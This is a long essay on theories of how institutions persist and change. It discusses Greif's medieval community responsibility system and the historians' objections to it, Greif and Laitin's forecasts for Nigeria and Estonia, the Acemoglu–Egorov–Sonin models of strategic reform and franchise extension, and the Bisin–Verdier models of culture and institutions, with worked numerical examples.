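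Defaulters also found it easier to move. Between 1254 and 1298 Florence signed at least twelve treaties under which cities could detain each other's runaway merchants. As towns became more diverse, their people had less reason to agree on the system's merits. Rich merchants could get credit on their own names, so they gained little from collective liability, and they could lose valuable goods they kept abroad if a stranger from their town defaulted. Artisans and shopkeepers lost foreign customers in every dispute. When wealthy merchants took control of Florence in the second half of the thirteenth century, they began signing treaties to move away from the system. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish it. England had abolished it for debts in 1275.

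Greif's evidence for the decline is weaker than his evidence for the system itself. For example, he reports that the number of debts registered with the English royal chancery, an expensive alternative, grew 43-fold between 1257 and 1271, but this was a rise from 1 to 43, with only 4 in 1269. Most of the increase took place in two years, so it could reflect a change in registration practice as easily as a failing system of credit.

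The English also went on using collective liability long after they had abolished it. It was mentioned in 42% of the mayor of London's surviving letters on economic matters from 1324–33, and in 35% of those from 1360–70. About half of the later ones concerned contracts. The first results of abolition were bad. According to a statute of 1283, merchants were growing poor because they had no quick way to recover their debts. The old system must still have been useful when Parliament ended it.

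London's exemption fits the theory poorly. Greif predicts that the largest towns will want to leave first, and London was the largest in England. But its merchants obtained their exemption in the 1130s, more than a century before the supposed decline, and they kept the right to seize other people's goods. This looks more like a favoured city using its bargaining power than an institution eroding.

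Greif writes only that the system may have undermined itself. As with eBay, whether it did depends on how much of the growth the system caused. Europe's population was rising anyway, and towns would have become larger and more anonymous even if their merchants had traded only for cash.

### The historians' objections

Lars Boerner and Albrecht Ritschl accept most of Greif's description but argue that the system lasted much longer. In *The Economic History of Sovereignty* (2008), they write that the conditions Greif describes persisted in much of Europe into the seventeenth and even the eighteenth century. In *Communal Responsibility and the Coexistence of Money and Credit Under Anonymous Matching* (2011), they describe the system as short-lived in England but highly persistent in Germany and Italy, where it developed into an elaborate network of trade treaties.

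The system's longer survival in Germany and Italy is a serious problem for the claim that growth destroyed it. Italy had bigger cities and busier trade, so the system should have collapsed there first. Greif recognises this. He answers that Germany had no central ruler who could provide anything better, and that Italy's oligarchs kept collective liability to protect their own property abroad while abandoning it for ordinary commercial debts. He also stresses how costly the system was in Germany, where merchants hired feudal lords to extract compensation by force. Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 such feuds between 1380 and 1433.

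The reply explains why Germans would keep a bad system, but it changes the theory. Under the original theory, an institution that has stopped being self-enforcing should fail whether or not a replacement is ready. If the German system lasted for centuries, towns there presumably still did best by taking part. England differed in having a royal court that could collect debts. Like the village farmer's savings, such a court makes losing the old arrangement less harmful. Unless the system itself produced the court, the court is mostly an outside change. Greif suggests a link by arguing that expanding markets created a demand for state courts, but that demand does not explain why England could supply them and Germany could not.

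Boerner and Ritschl also doubt that large states were good for credit. They argue that kings tended to sacrifice long-term trade to short-term revenue, and that merchants often felt safer among small states that competed for their business. They also see a different internal weakness in collective liability, which insured each merchant's creditors at the expense of his fellow citizens. Because the merchant wasn't charged for this insurance, he was encouraged to take excessive risks. They argue that business partnerships, whose members could watch one another closely, arose partly to solve this problem.

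A more direct attack concerns the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, which were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Greif treats them as a leading example of his system and says the authorities gave up legal power over visiting merchants, who remained subject to the laws of their home towns. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, reply that public courts enforced contracts at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of courts and, from the 1170s, appointed special wardens for the fairs. In 1245 the count placed merchants from Rome, Tuscany, Lombardy and Provence under his own direct jurisdiction at one of the fairs. Foreigners could also use town and church courts, and sometimes chose to.

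This undermines the claim that medieval merchants had no impartial court to turn to, at least in Champagne. It does not show that collective punishment was unimportant there, since some of Edwards and Ogilvie's own examples are collective threats. In the 1240s the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza after some Piacenzans robbed travellers on their way to his fairs. In the 1280s his wardens threatened to exclude all citizens of Artois because a toll-keeper there had imprisoned a merchant. The fairs seem to have combined a prince's courts with the pressure on whole communities that Greif describes.

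Edwards and Ogilvie also date the fairs' decline later than many historians do. Tax revenue from five of the six fairs peaked at 8,383 livres in 1296 and fell to 3,320 by 1298–99. Edwards and Ogilvie blame the decline on the policies of the French kings, who had taken over Champagne in 1285. By these figures, the fairs were still thriving two decades after England abolished collective liability for debt. But the figures don't settle the cause, since hidden erosion would also produce a sudden fall after years of prosperity.

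Greif's *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) answers the same critics, Edwards and Ogilvie, on another case. They had argued that eleventh-century Jewish merchants in the Mediterranean relied on law to control their agents. Greif uses letters and quantitative evidence to defend his view that the merchants relied mainly on reputation and that courts had a marginal role. Even if he is right about those merchants, the finding may not apply to Champagne two centuries later, where the courts were different.

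More broadly, Sheilagh Ogilvie thinks economic historians too readily assume that institutions survive because they are efficient. She argues that conflict over who gets what better explains serfdom, guilds and village communities. Greif explicitly denies assuming that the community responsibility system existed because it was efficient. His explanation of its end in Florence, where rich merchants got rid of a system that helped poorer ones, is close to the kind Ogilvie prefers. On this account, the system ended there through deliberate politics, with little sign of the slow, unnoticed loss of motive that the general theory emphasises.

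*A Review of Avner Greif's Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (Clark, 2007) places Greif's book within a long-standing effort to show that institutions are the fundamental driver of all economic history. That claim is much larger than an account of medieval debt enforcement. Greif could be right about how towns enforced debts, and even about why they stopped, without having shown that such arrangements made Europe rich.

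### Nigeria, Estonia and the forecast

Greif and Laitin's modern cases, Nigeria and Estonia, concern ethnic voting, in which people support parties based on their ethnic group. No voter can change this pattern alone, because when all the parties represent ethnic groups, a person who ignores ethnicity has less influence over what their own group receives. Greif and Laitin add that both countries inherited a belief that ethnic differences are natural and permanent. Britain had governed Nigeria through tribal chiefs, and the Soviet Union had recorded a nationality in every citizen's passport.

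At independence in 1960, Nigeria had three regions, each with a party for its largest ethnic group. After a civil war over the attempted secession of the Eastern Region, the country had twelve states, and by 1996 it had 36. Each state receives federal money, most of it from oil, so a small group that can show it differs from its neighbours has a reason to demand its own state. Its members then have even more reason to think of themselves as separate. Greif and Laitin concluded that ethnic voting in Nigeria was self-reinforcing.

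But they say themselves that oil and federalism were outside the institution. They also based much of the argument on the claim that Nigeria's ethnic composition would stay the same. A stable composition might stop ethnic voting from weakening, but it would not by itself make ethnic voting self-reinforcing as they define the term.

Estonia was divided between Estonians and Russian speakers, most of whose families had arrived under Soviet rule. Citizenship laws after independence in 1991 kept most of the Russian speakers, about 30% of the population, from voting in national elections. At first this united them in opposition. But they regarded Estonian language and culture as prestigious, and learning the language gave access to citizenship, better opportunities and European institutions. Greif and Laitin expected young Russian speakers to assimilate and the ethnic divide to fade in the longer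 term, perhaps to be replaced by a class divide.

Their quasi-parameter was ethnic fractionalisation, the probability that two people picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. Census figures show that this feature, which was supposed to undermine ethnic voting, hardly changed in two decades. In 2000 Estonia's population was 67.9% Estonian and 25.6% Russian, which, with the smaller groups, gives a probability of about 0.47. In 2021 it was 69.1% Estonian and 23.7% Russian, and the probability was still about 0.47. The arrival of Ukrainian refugees from 2022 then raised it slightly.

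Other changes went in the expected direction. By 2021 about half of the people whose first language was not Estonian could speak it, up from well under half in 2000. The share of residents without citizenship fell from about a third in 1992 to under 5%, although some became Russian rather than Estonian citizens. Parties that openly represented Russian speakers won seats in parliament in 1995 and 1999 but have won none since.

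Their voters mostly moved to the Centre Party, an Estonian-led party that has long been the first choice of Russian speakers. It came first in Tallinn's local elections in October 2025 and was strongest in Russian-speaking districts. People can evidently learn a language, and even get a passport, without starting to vote like the majority. The forecast assumed that assimilation would change how people identify themselves, but fluency has changed this less than Greif and Laitin expected.

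Estonia's government has since stopped relying on gradual incentives. In 2022 parliament voted to make all schooling Estonian-language, starting with kindergartens and the first and fourth grades in 2024 and finishing by 2030. In March 2025, with Russia's war in Ukraine in its fourth year, parliament ended the right of Russian and Belarusian citizens to vote in local elections, effective immediately, and that of stateless residents, effective after that October's elections. If the divide fades now, it will be hard to tell whether assimilation under the old arrangement or the new laws caused it.

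Events in Nigeria have roughly matched what Greif and Laitin expected. In the 2023 presidential election Peter Obi, who is Igbo, won more than three quarters of the vote in each of the five mainly Igbo states. By 2025 dozens of groups were asking the National Assembly for new states. But voting did not always follow ethnic lines. Obi also carried Lagos, in the Yoruba south-west, and the winner, Bola Tinubu, a Yoruba, depended on a good deal of northern support. Continued ethnic voting was also the easier half of the forecast, since anyone who assumed no change would have predicted it without a theory.

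In Estonia, that same assumption would also have been more accurate so far. Greif and Laitin set no date for their forecast, so it has not strictly failed. But a forecast that Russian speakers would vote much like Estonians with similar incomes by 2025 would have been wrong.

### What a few chosen cases can show

Cases like these can show that a mechanism is possible and that it fits documents from the time. Greif's work on collective liability also explains odd details that would otherwise seem unrelated, such as why merchants at the fairs lodged together by town and why a town fined a citizen whose default had made the others lose their goods. Those details support his account of how the system held together. The cases are much weaker evidence of how often institutions destroy themselves, because Greif and Laitin did not sample institutions and count how many eroded.

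Greif and Laitin mention changes in wealth, patronage, the strength of the commoners, clan identity and norms of revenge. With only Genoa and Venice to compare, the outcomes alone can't show which of these five changes mattered. Many other Italian cities hired a podestà, but Greif notes that in Pisa the office served one faction's domination over another, so having a podestà is a poor guide to how a city's government worked. A historian could instead record whether a clan's share of the spoils depended on its strength in each city, and then check whether clans built more towers, married less often outside their own alliances and went to war sooner where it did.

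## The view that groups change institutions with an eye to what follows

The rich merchants who took control of Florence and began signing away collective liability were changing an institution on purpose. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2020) study this kind of change in *Institutional Change and Institutional Persistence*. A political institution determines both today's policies and who will have the power to choose tomorrow's institution, so a group that is thinking of sharing power has to consider what the people it lets in will do next. They use this problem to explain both why institutions last and why they change.

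Their account is almost the reverse of Greif and Laitin's. The valley families kept the peace without looking ahead, until the temptation to raid became too strong. Here everyone looks ahead, and because of this, an institution may last even though nobody much likes it.

### How today's rulers choose tomorrow's

Suppose, for illustration, that a kingdom has three possible arrangements and that the elite does best under a limited monarchy. Merchants who have a say over taxes invest more, which makes the elite's land and offices more valuable.

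| | Who chooses the next arrangement | Elite's yearly payoff | Middle class's yearly payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Absolutism** | the elite | 5 | 1 |
| **Limited monarchy** | the middle class | 8 | 4 |
| **Democracy** | the voters, who keep it | 2 | 6 |

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin analyse choices like these using a Markov voting equilibrium, a rule that specifies which arrangement follows each present one. The rule is an equilibrium if no group with the power to decide would prefer a different next arrangement after considering everything that would follow. "Markov" means that the next step depends only on the present arrangement, so old promises and grudges have no effect. "Voting" covers any way of deciding, from a parliamentary majority to a king's command.

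Formally, let u_i(s) be group i's payoff from a year under arrangement s, let φ(s) be the arrangement that follows s, and let β be the weight a group puts on next year compared with this one, as δ was for the traders. The value to group i of entering s is

V_i(s) = u_i(s) + βV_i(φ(s)).

The rule φ is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions for every s:

- No coalition with the power to decide under s has members who all strictly prefer some other reachable arrangement y, meaning that V_i(y) > V_i(φ(s)) for each of them.
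- Some coalition with that power likes φ(s) at least as much as another year of s, meaning that V_i(φ(s)) ≥ V_i(s) for each of its members.

The definition is circular, because the values and the rule depend on each other. One can solve a simple case by working backward. The voters keep democracy, so its value is known. One can use that value to work out what the middle class would do under a limited monarchy, and then what the elite would do under absolutism.

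The simplest result is that nothing changes. If the people in power like what an institution gives them, they keep the institution, so they are still in power to make the same choice next year. Acemoglu and colleagues call this extreme case institutional stasis.

Rulers have a reason to change an institution when a different one would suit them better, even if it gives someone else power. A king who can raise taxes at will may find that nobody invests, and he might be richer with a parliament that could stop him. Douglass North and Barry Weingast made this kind of argument about seventeenth-century England in 1989, describing Parliament as a commitment to low taxes.

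People without power can also force a change. They can't vote, but they can strike, riot or try to overthrow the government, and rulers may share power to prevent this. In the opposite case, called strategic stability, the powerful would like a different arrangement but keep the present one because they fear what the change would lead to.

### The slippery slope

In the kingdom, the elite can keep absolutism and get 5 every year. If it agrees to a limited monarchy, it gets 8 in the first year. But the middle class then moves to democracy, which pays it 6 instead of 4, and the elite gets 2 a year from then on. Multiplying the discounted sum of 8, 2, 2, … by (1 − β) turns it into a yearly average:

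(1 − β) × 8 + β × 2 = 8 − 6β.

The elite reforms if reform is worth more than 5 on average, which requires β to be below one half. When β is 0.3, reform is worth an average of 6.2 and the elite reforms, but when β is 0.8, it is worth 3.2 and absolutism stays.

Both groups would be better off in a limited monarchy than under absolutism. The elite would agree to one immediately if the middle class could make a binding promise to stop there. But the middle class would be in charge under a limited monarchy, and it would gain 2 a year by breaking the promise. Unless some rule can bind the middle class, a patient elite will refuse a reform that both groups want.

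Reform raises the elite's payoff by 3 in the first year and lowers it by 3 in every later year. An elite that could see only the first year would reform, however patient it was. The further ahead it can see and the more it cares about later years, the less it favors reform. Patience made cooperation possible among the traders, but here it prevents a change that would benefit everyone.

More foresight doesn't always mean less reform, because the result depends on which institution the changes eventually lead to. Suppose democracy would itself give way after a year to a workers' state that paid the middle class only 1. Moving to democracy would then be worth 6 − 5β to the middle class, compared with 4 for staying where it was. If its β was above 0.4 it would stay, and an elite that foresaw this could safely reform and receive 8 a year permanently. In 2012 Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin concluded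 more generally that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives that powerful groups would prefer are themselves unstable.

Kevin Roberts had studied a similar problem in a model of voting in clubs, which circulated from 1999. A sailing club, for example, might admit people in a fixed order, keenest first, and set its size by majority vote. The less keen people are, the bigger they want the club to be. In a club of three, the second-keenest member has the deciding vote and would like five members. In a club of five, the third-keenest would have the deciding vote and would like nine. The second-keenest member may therefore keep the club at three, because a club of five could then grow to nine.

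Slow erosion can also occur on this view. With a β of 0.7, reform is worth 3.8 to the elite. The elite does nothing as the yearly yield of absolutism slips from 5 to 4.5 and then to 4, but it reforms once the yield falls below 3.8. A historian would again see a long calm and then an abrupt change. The difference from the valley is that the elite has been watching the yield all along and knows when it will act.

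### Soviet reform in the 1980s

The Soviet Union's last years look a lot like the slippery slope. In 1968 Soviet leaders sent tanks to stop Czechoslovakia's attempt at a more liberal communism because they feared where it would lead. By the time Mikhail Gorbachev took over in 1985, the economy had been slowing for years, so there was less to lose by trying something else. Gorbachev wanted to revive the system under Communist rule, but looser censorship and partly competitive elections in 1989 gave power to people who wanted to go further. The party gave up its constitutional monopoly on power in 1990, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of 1991.

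Strategic stability explains the earlier refusal to reform better than it explains the reform. If Gorbachev foresaw the outcome, it is hard to see why he went ahead with the reforms, even with a stagnant economy. If it surprised him, the most important player lacked the foresight the equilibrium requires.

Suppose we change the kingdom example so that an elite with a β of 0.8 thinks a limited monarchy has only a 10% chance of turning into democracy each year. Reform then looks worth an average of about 6.3 to the elite, compared with 3.2 if democracy is certain to come next. This elite will reform whenever it puts the yearly chance below 25%. An elite that is patient and thinks decades ahead may therefore still set off a move to democracy that it doesn't want, because it has misjudged the people it is about to empower.

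### The vote as a promise

In nineteenth-century Britain, the rich gave the vote to poorer people who could use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, explain this as a way to prevent revolution. The rich could have offered the poor money instead, but the poor knew that the rich would have no reason to keep paying once the unrest passed. The vote was a more believable promise because the poor would still have it then. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) later issued a correction to the paper.

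Suppose the poor get 1 a year when the rich pay them nothing, and 3 when the rich pay as much tax as anyone can collect from them. A revolution would give the poor 2.5 a year, since it would destroy part of the country's wealth. Revolution is possible only in some years, a share q of the total, and β is one half. If the rich pay up only in those years, the poor can expect 3 this year and an average of 1 + 2q in later years, so the offer is worth

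½ × 3 + ½ × (1 + 2q) = 2 + q.

If revolution is possible one year in ten, this comes to 2.1, and the poor would rather revolt. The vote gives them 3 every year, so the rich extend it. If revolution is possible in six years out of ten, the offer is worth 2.6. The poor accept it, and the rich keep power. (With q between one third and one half, the result is less tidy. Poor people who expected the vote at the next crisis would settle for money in this one, which would tempt the rich to put off reform.)

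In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, a working class that can often threaten revolution is, surprisingly, less likely to get the vote. They think this may explain why Germany became a full democracy only in 1919, after military defeat. It had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century, and the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, responded with a welfare state while a narrow elite kept control.

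Acemoglu and Robinson also describe how elite rule can undermine itself. While there is no unrest, the rich pay no tax and invest their income, but the poor can't afford to invest. Inequality grows every year, so the poor could gain more and more by seizing the elite's wealth. The elite could have bought off an early threat with money, but to head off a later one they have to give the poor the vote. The rich might do better as a group if they invested less, but each decides alone, and nobody gives up a profitable investment to protect the whole class. So an institution can narrow the range of conditions in which it survives even when everyone understands what is happening.

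### When voters expect to become somebody else

Alexis de Tocqueville argued in the 1830s that social mobility helps keep democracy stable. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Social Mobility and Stability of Democracy*, show that it can also do the opposite. In their example, 40% of people are rich, 20% are middle class and 40% are poor. These groups' favourite policies are 1, 0 and −1 respectively, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between the actual policy and their favourite. The group in power today chooses today's policy and who will rule tomorrow. In a democracy the middle class decides, because the median voter belongs to it.

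The example first supports Tocqueville. If the rich rule and everyone will stay in their present class, the rich keep power. But suppose everyone will be randomly reassigned to a class, so that a rich person has a 40% chance of being poor tomorrow. The policy that minimises this person's expected loss is then 0, the policy the middle class prefers, so the rich choose democracy.

If a society starts as a democracy and 60% of the middle class will become rich, trading places with some of the rich, a middle-class voter expects a loss of 0.6 if democracy continues, because that is the chance of wanting a policy of 1 and getting 0. The expected loss is 0.4 if the rich rule, so the middle class votes to hand them power. Any share above one half has the same effect. If middle-class people are as likely to fall as to rise, they keep democracy, because those who fell would lose heavily under the rule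 of the rich.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that social mobility makes democracy more stable if the median voter's preferences in the distant future will be close to their present ones, and less stable otherwise. They note that mobility seems to have been high in Weimar Germany before Hitler came to power. One country is weak evidence, and a high overall rate of mobility doesn't show that voters in the middle expected to rise.

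The calculation becomes much harder over many periods. If between a quarter and a half of the middle class moves up each period and β is 0.8, a middle-class voter wants the middle class to rule next period but the rich to rule later. This voter wants to keep democracy today if they expect it to end tomorrow, but wants to end it now if they expect it to last. No fixed plan is an equilibrium, and one exists only if voters choose at random, with the right probabilities.

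Roger Lagunoff has a more general test for when a voting rule will last. A rule is stable if people who use it to choose the next rule choose to keep it. Lagunoff finds that this depends on whether the people who decide the outcome today will be happy with the decisions made under the same rule tomorrow. Majority rule is stable in many common settings where a rule that gives the wealthy more votes is not. When votes depend on wealth, people's saving and spending shift the votes, so those who decide today may expect to disagree with those who will decide later. In the mobility example, even majority rule can be unstable, because today's median voter expects to have moved up by tomorrow.

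Whether democracy undermines itself in this way depends partly on whether it causes the mobility, which it might. Acemoglu and Robinson report that the share of British ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, after the vote had reached many working men. The main mobility model takes the rate of mobility as given, but in a working-paper version Acemoglu and colleagues let people choose it. In that version, the middle class loses from mobility at the bottom, and the rich and the poor may unite against mobility at the top.

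### Path-dependent change

In their 2020 essay, Acemoglu and colleagues argue that most institutions are changing all the time, although economists and political scientists often explain a country's present by an institution that has supposedly stayed the same for centuries. In their account, the past shapes the direction in which institutions change and how they respond to shocks, a pattern the essay terms path-dependent change.

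In the franchise model, an early transfer to the poor can make them rich enough to invest for themselves. Inequality then stops growing, so another transfer will be enough to meet the next threat of revolution. For example, after the Communist victory in China, the governments of South Korea and Taiwan feared revolution at home and gave land to the poor. South Korea redistributed half its farmland, and Taiwan about a quarter. Both countries stayed fairly equal and did not become democracies until much later. In Britain, by contrast, serious unrest came when inequality was already high, and the elite had to give up some of its power.

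All of these countries changed, but how unequal they were when the threat came influenced what they became. Greif's related idea of hysteresis concerns why old institutions survive shocks. Path-dependent change also covers cases where the institution doesn't survive but its history affects what replaces it.

Changing the rules sometimes changes the results very little. Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* proposes an explanation of how economic institutions can outlast political ones and illustrates it with the American South. Slavery ended with the Civil War and freed men gained the vote, but the planters kept most of their land. Within a few decades, the planters and their allies had taken the vote away, and much of the region still relied on cheap Black labour.

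### Who counts as a player

These models treat the elite as one player and the poor as another. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by assuming that everyone on each side wants the same thing and that anyone who doesn't join a revolution can be excluded from its gains. They mention that people might stay at home because they expect others to, but set this coordination problem aside. For Greif and Laitin, it is one of the main reasons institutions last. People who would all like to revolt but don't expect others to join them are in the same position as the village that can't move its market to Thursday.

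Treating the elite as one player is just as doubtful in some places. Genoa's clans could not agree on peace with each other, let alone on a plan for the commoners. The mobility model also excludes arrangements in which groups with different aims must agree before anything changes, although many constitutions require this.

The models also assume that the players know one another's payoffs and can foresee where every reform would lead. How well real people do this is an empirical question, and the Soviet case gives some reason to doubt that they do it well.

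### How far the history supports the view

The British evidence for the franchise theory includes politicians' statements and the timing of reforms. When Earl Grey, the prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." Riots had broken out across the countryside the year before. Before the next big extension of the vote, in 1867, an economic slump had caused hardship, and crowds had rioted in Hyde Park. In the quieter 1850s, the House of Commons was mostly hostile to further reform. The timing is better evidence than Grey's speech, since a politician trying to persuade a reluctant Parliament has good reason to talk about revolution.

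The 1832 reform still fits the model badly. In the model, giving the vote to a minority of the poor achieves nothing, because the rich can still outvote them and have made no binding promise. But the Reform Act left only 813,000 people with the vote and about 23 million without it. Acemoglu and Robinson say that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. No doubt it would, but the best-known quotation then supports a more complicated theory than the one they worked out.

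Acemoglu and Robinson consider three rival explanations for why elites extended the vote. The first, that Enlightenment ideas persuaded the elite, does not easily explain why those ideas took so much longer to work in Germany and Sweden than in Britain and France. They also find little sign that the British middle classes wanted workers to vote. Party competition is a stronger explanation, since Benjamin Disraeli, who had helped defeat a Liberal reform bill in 1866, got a more radical one through the next year. But the 1867 Act increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, where Disraeli's Conservatives were strong, and they lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that both parties thought reform was coming and fought over its terms. They accept that changing values were the main reason British women got the vote, since the suffragettes' campaign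 of bombing and sabotage never threatened a revolution.

The theory also predicts that democracy will redistribute income. Inequality in England and Wales did fall after the reforms. By one estimate the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for complete equality to 1 when one person has everything, fell from 0.627 in 1871 to 0.443 in 1901. But Liberal governments introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and minimum wages between 1906 and 1914, after most of that fall. Wider schooling and labour laws came earlier and may have helped. The number of skilled workers also grew, which might have reduced inequality without any reform.

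In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, a later study of many countries, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues also complicate the prediction. They find that democracy does not reduce inequality everywhere, even when inequality is measured after taxes and benefits. They also find some evidence that inequality tends to increase under democracy where land ownership is very unequal or the economy has already moved far from farming. People may still have demanded the vote because they expected it to make them better off, but the model also assumes that they were right.

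Germany is the most interesting case because the model explains a pattern that at first looks backwards, though classifying the country takes some judgement. All German men over 25 could vote in national elections from the early 1870s, earlier than in Britain. Acemoglu and Robinson don't count this as democracy because landlords controlled voting in the countryside and parliament could not appoint ministers. That is reasonable, but Britain's early reforms also left landlords with much control, and the vote there was not secret until 1872.

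Strategic stability is even harder to test, since the usual evidence for it is that nothing happened. An elite that fears the next step behaves like one that is content. Historians could look for rulers who privately admitted that a reform would benefit them but rejected it because of where it would lead. They could also look for cases where an outside power or a new law blocked the next step. If fear of that step had held the elite back, the reform should have followed soon after.

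## The view that institutions change people's values

In the accounts described so far, institutions change people's wealth, numbers and power but mostly not their values. The valley families did not learn to enjoy raiding, nor did the elites who shared power come to believe in democracy. But Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute women's suffrage in Britain to changing values, and Genoa's clans taught their members to put the clan before the city. Some economists therefore treat values as the factor that slowly changes. On their account, institutions affect which values parents pass on, and the resulting mix of values affects which institutions the next generation keeps.

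### How a trait spreads

Bisin and Verdier (2024), in *On the Joint Evolution of Culture and Political Institutions*, describe a society with two political groups, such as an elite and everyone else. One of the groups contains people with two different traits, for example a love of leisure and a willingness to work. Two numbers describe the society at any time. The first, q, is the share of the mixed group that has the first trait. The second, β, is the weight that the government gives to the mixed group's interests, which here stands for political institutions. (It has nothing to do with the β that measured patience in the kingdom.)

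In each generation, the government chooses a policy and people choose how to act. The policy affects how much it matters to have one trait or the other. Parents want their children to share their values, and they try harder when more depends on it. A child who doesn't take after the parents learns from other people. The share with the first trait then changes by

q_{t+1} − q_t = q_t(1 − q_t)S.

S measures how much better the first trait spreads than the second. The factor q(1 − q) makes change slow when nearly everyone has the same trait. When parents do the teaching,

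S = w((1 − q)ΔV₁) − w(qΔV₂),

where ΔV₁ is how much a parent with the first trait would lose, by the parent's own standards, if the child grew up with the second. ΔV₂ is the same for the other parents, and w is a function that rises with its argument. Parents in a small minority try especially hard, because a child who learns from strangers will probably pick up the majority's trait.

Suppose w(x) is 0.2x, ΔV₁ is 3, ΔV₂ is 1, and half the group has each trait. Then S is 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.5), or 0.2, and the first trait's share rises from 50% to 55% in a generation. It stops rising at 75%, where q/(1 − q) equals ΔV₁/ΔV₂. If a new policy made the two traits matter equally to parents, the share would drift back to 50% without the government trying to persuade anyone.

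Institutions change in this model because rulers can't bind themselves. Like the king whose subjects wouldn't invest while he could tax them at will, they can do better by giving more weight to a group that would choose lower taxes. Bisin and Verdier write this as

p(β_{t+1}, q) = p^com(β_t, q).

The right side is the policy that today's rulers would promise if people believed them. The left side is the policy that tomorrow's division of power will produce, so the rulers choose the division that makes the two sides equal. They don't consider how their successors will divide power, unlike the players in a voting equilibrium.

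### Reinforcing, opposing and circling

In one of Bisin and Verdier's examples, an elite of idle aristocrats and hard-working bourgeois lives partly by taxing workers. If the bourgeois are numerous enough, the elite gives workers some power over taxes to encourage them to work more. Lower taxes leave the elite less unearned income, so aristocrats have less reason to raise their children for a life of leisure. The next elite is more bourgeois and gives up more power. Bisin and Verdier call culture and institutions complements when they reinforce each other like this.

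The process may never start if the elite is powerful enough to tax workers down to bare subsistence. At that point, a higher tax makes them work harder to survive, so overtaxing no longer reduces output and the elite loses its main reason to share power.

Culture and institutions can also be substitutes, each making the other less necessary. For example, some citizens volunteer for public causes and watch corrupt officials. Giving citizens more power encourages parents to pass on these habits. But once many citizens are watching the officials, formal power matters less, and some of it goes back to the elite.

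A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reform would raise β by 0.10 if values stayed the same, and that in the long run each rise in β raises q by half as much. If each rise in q also raises β by half as much, the total increase in β is

0.10/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.133.

If each rise in q instead lowers β by half as much, the total is 0.10/(1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 0.08. Changing values add a third to the reform in the first case and remove a fifth of it in the second. Bisin and Verdier call this proportion the cultural multiplier. When culture and institutions reinforce each other too strongly, the society doesn't settle at any mixture, and one trait or group takes over.

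Substitutes can also produce swings in power. If institutions adjust faster than values, power in the second case jumps by 0.10 and then slips back to 0.08 as civic habits spread. Bisin and Verdier show that lasting cycles, which follow the same equations as predator and prey populations, are possible when both groups contain a mix of traits. A trait that spreads among the elite may increase the elite's power, and the resulting policies may help a rival trait spread among everyone else. As the rival trait spreads, the elite loses power, policy turns against the elite's trait, and both traits decline until the cycle begins again.

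The historical evidence for these patterns is thin. Bisin and Verdier cite work by Sara Lowes and colleagues on the Kuba Kingdom, a well-organised state in seventeenth-century Central Africa. In field experiments, Lowes and colleagues found that the kingdom had left weaker norms of rule-following and more cheating for money, which suggests that effective government had substituted for honesty. A study of the Congo Free State found the reverse. People in areas where rubber companies had once held concessions had more helpful attitudes but worse economic outcomes. Bisin and Verdier count forced mining labour in Peru and Bolivia as a case of complements because it left lower living standards and less education. But these outcomes are hardly values, so this case supports their theory less than the other two.

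### A violent group that becomes too large

Bisin and Verdier (2020), in *Phase Diagrams in Historical Economics*, also give an example of an institution that undermines itself by changing values. People meet in pairs and fight over whatever property the law doesn't protect. One group, here called fighters, has a culture that makes fighting less costly for them than for others. Suppose everyone starts with property worth 1, the law protects none of it, and each unit of fighting costs non-fighters four times as much as it costs fighters. Bisin and Verdier's formulas then give these average results, after subtracting the cost of the fight but not the cost of maintaining a fighting culture.

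| | Against a fighter | Against someone else |
|---|---|---|
| **A fighter ends with** | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| **Someone else ends with** | 0.08 | 0.50 |

With full protection, everyone would keep 1. Non-fighters always want protection, but fighters do better without it as long as most of the people they meet are easy victims. Without protection, a fighter averages 1.28 − 0.78q, where q is now the share of fighters in the population. This average drops below 1 once q passes 36%.

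A small, powerful group of fighters will therefore leave property unprotected. But this makes fighting a useful trait, so it spreads, and fighters increasingly meet each other. Eventually they too would gain from the rule of law, so they give power to the peaceful group, which protects property, and the fighting culture declines. If fighters hold only part of the power at first, this shift happens before they reach 36%. If they hold nearly all of it, the trait stops spreading too early for the shift to happen.

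In Greif and Laitin's terms, the share of fighters is a quasi-parameter, and lawlessness undermines itself by producing too many people who are good at exploiting it. A brief interruption can also have permanent effects. If the fighters lose power for long enough, their culture shrinks, and regaining the same amount of power may not restore the old order.

### Democratic values

Besley and Persson (2018), in *Democratic Values and Institutions*, use a similar idea to explain why some countries stay democratic while others keep switching. In their model, the group in power chooses between democracy and autocracy every period, and its last choice does not bind it. Its opponents would gain materially from democracy, but not enough to make protest worthwhile. Some citizens also value democracy for its own sake, and they may protest.

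Suppose an ordinary opponent of the government would gain 2 from democracy and lose 3 by protesting. That person stays at home even if success is certain. A citizen with democratic values also feels a gain of 2 from living in a democracy and a loss of at least 2 from living without one, so a successful protest is worth at least 6 to them. Rulers can safely choose autocracy when such citizens are scarce, but holding on to power by force becomes too risky when they are common. In between, the choice depends on how much the rulers would gain from autocracy that year, for example because they expect to lose an election or to control a lot of oil money.

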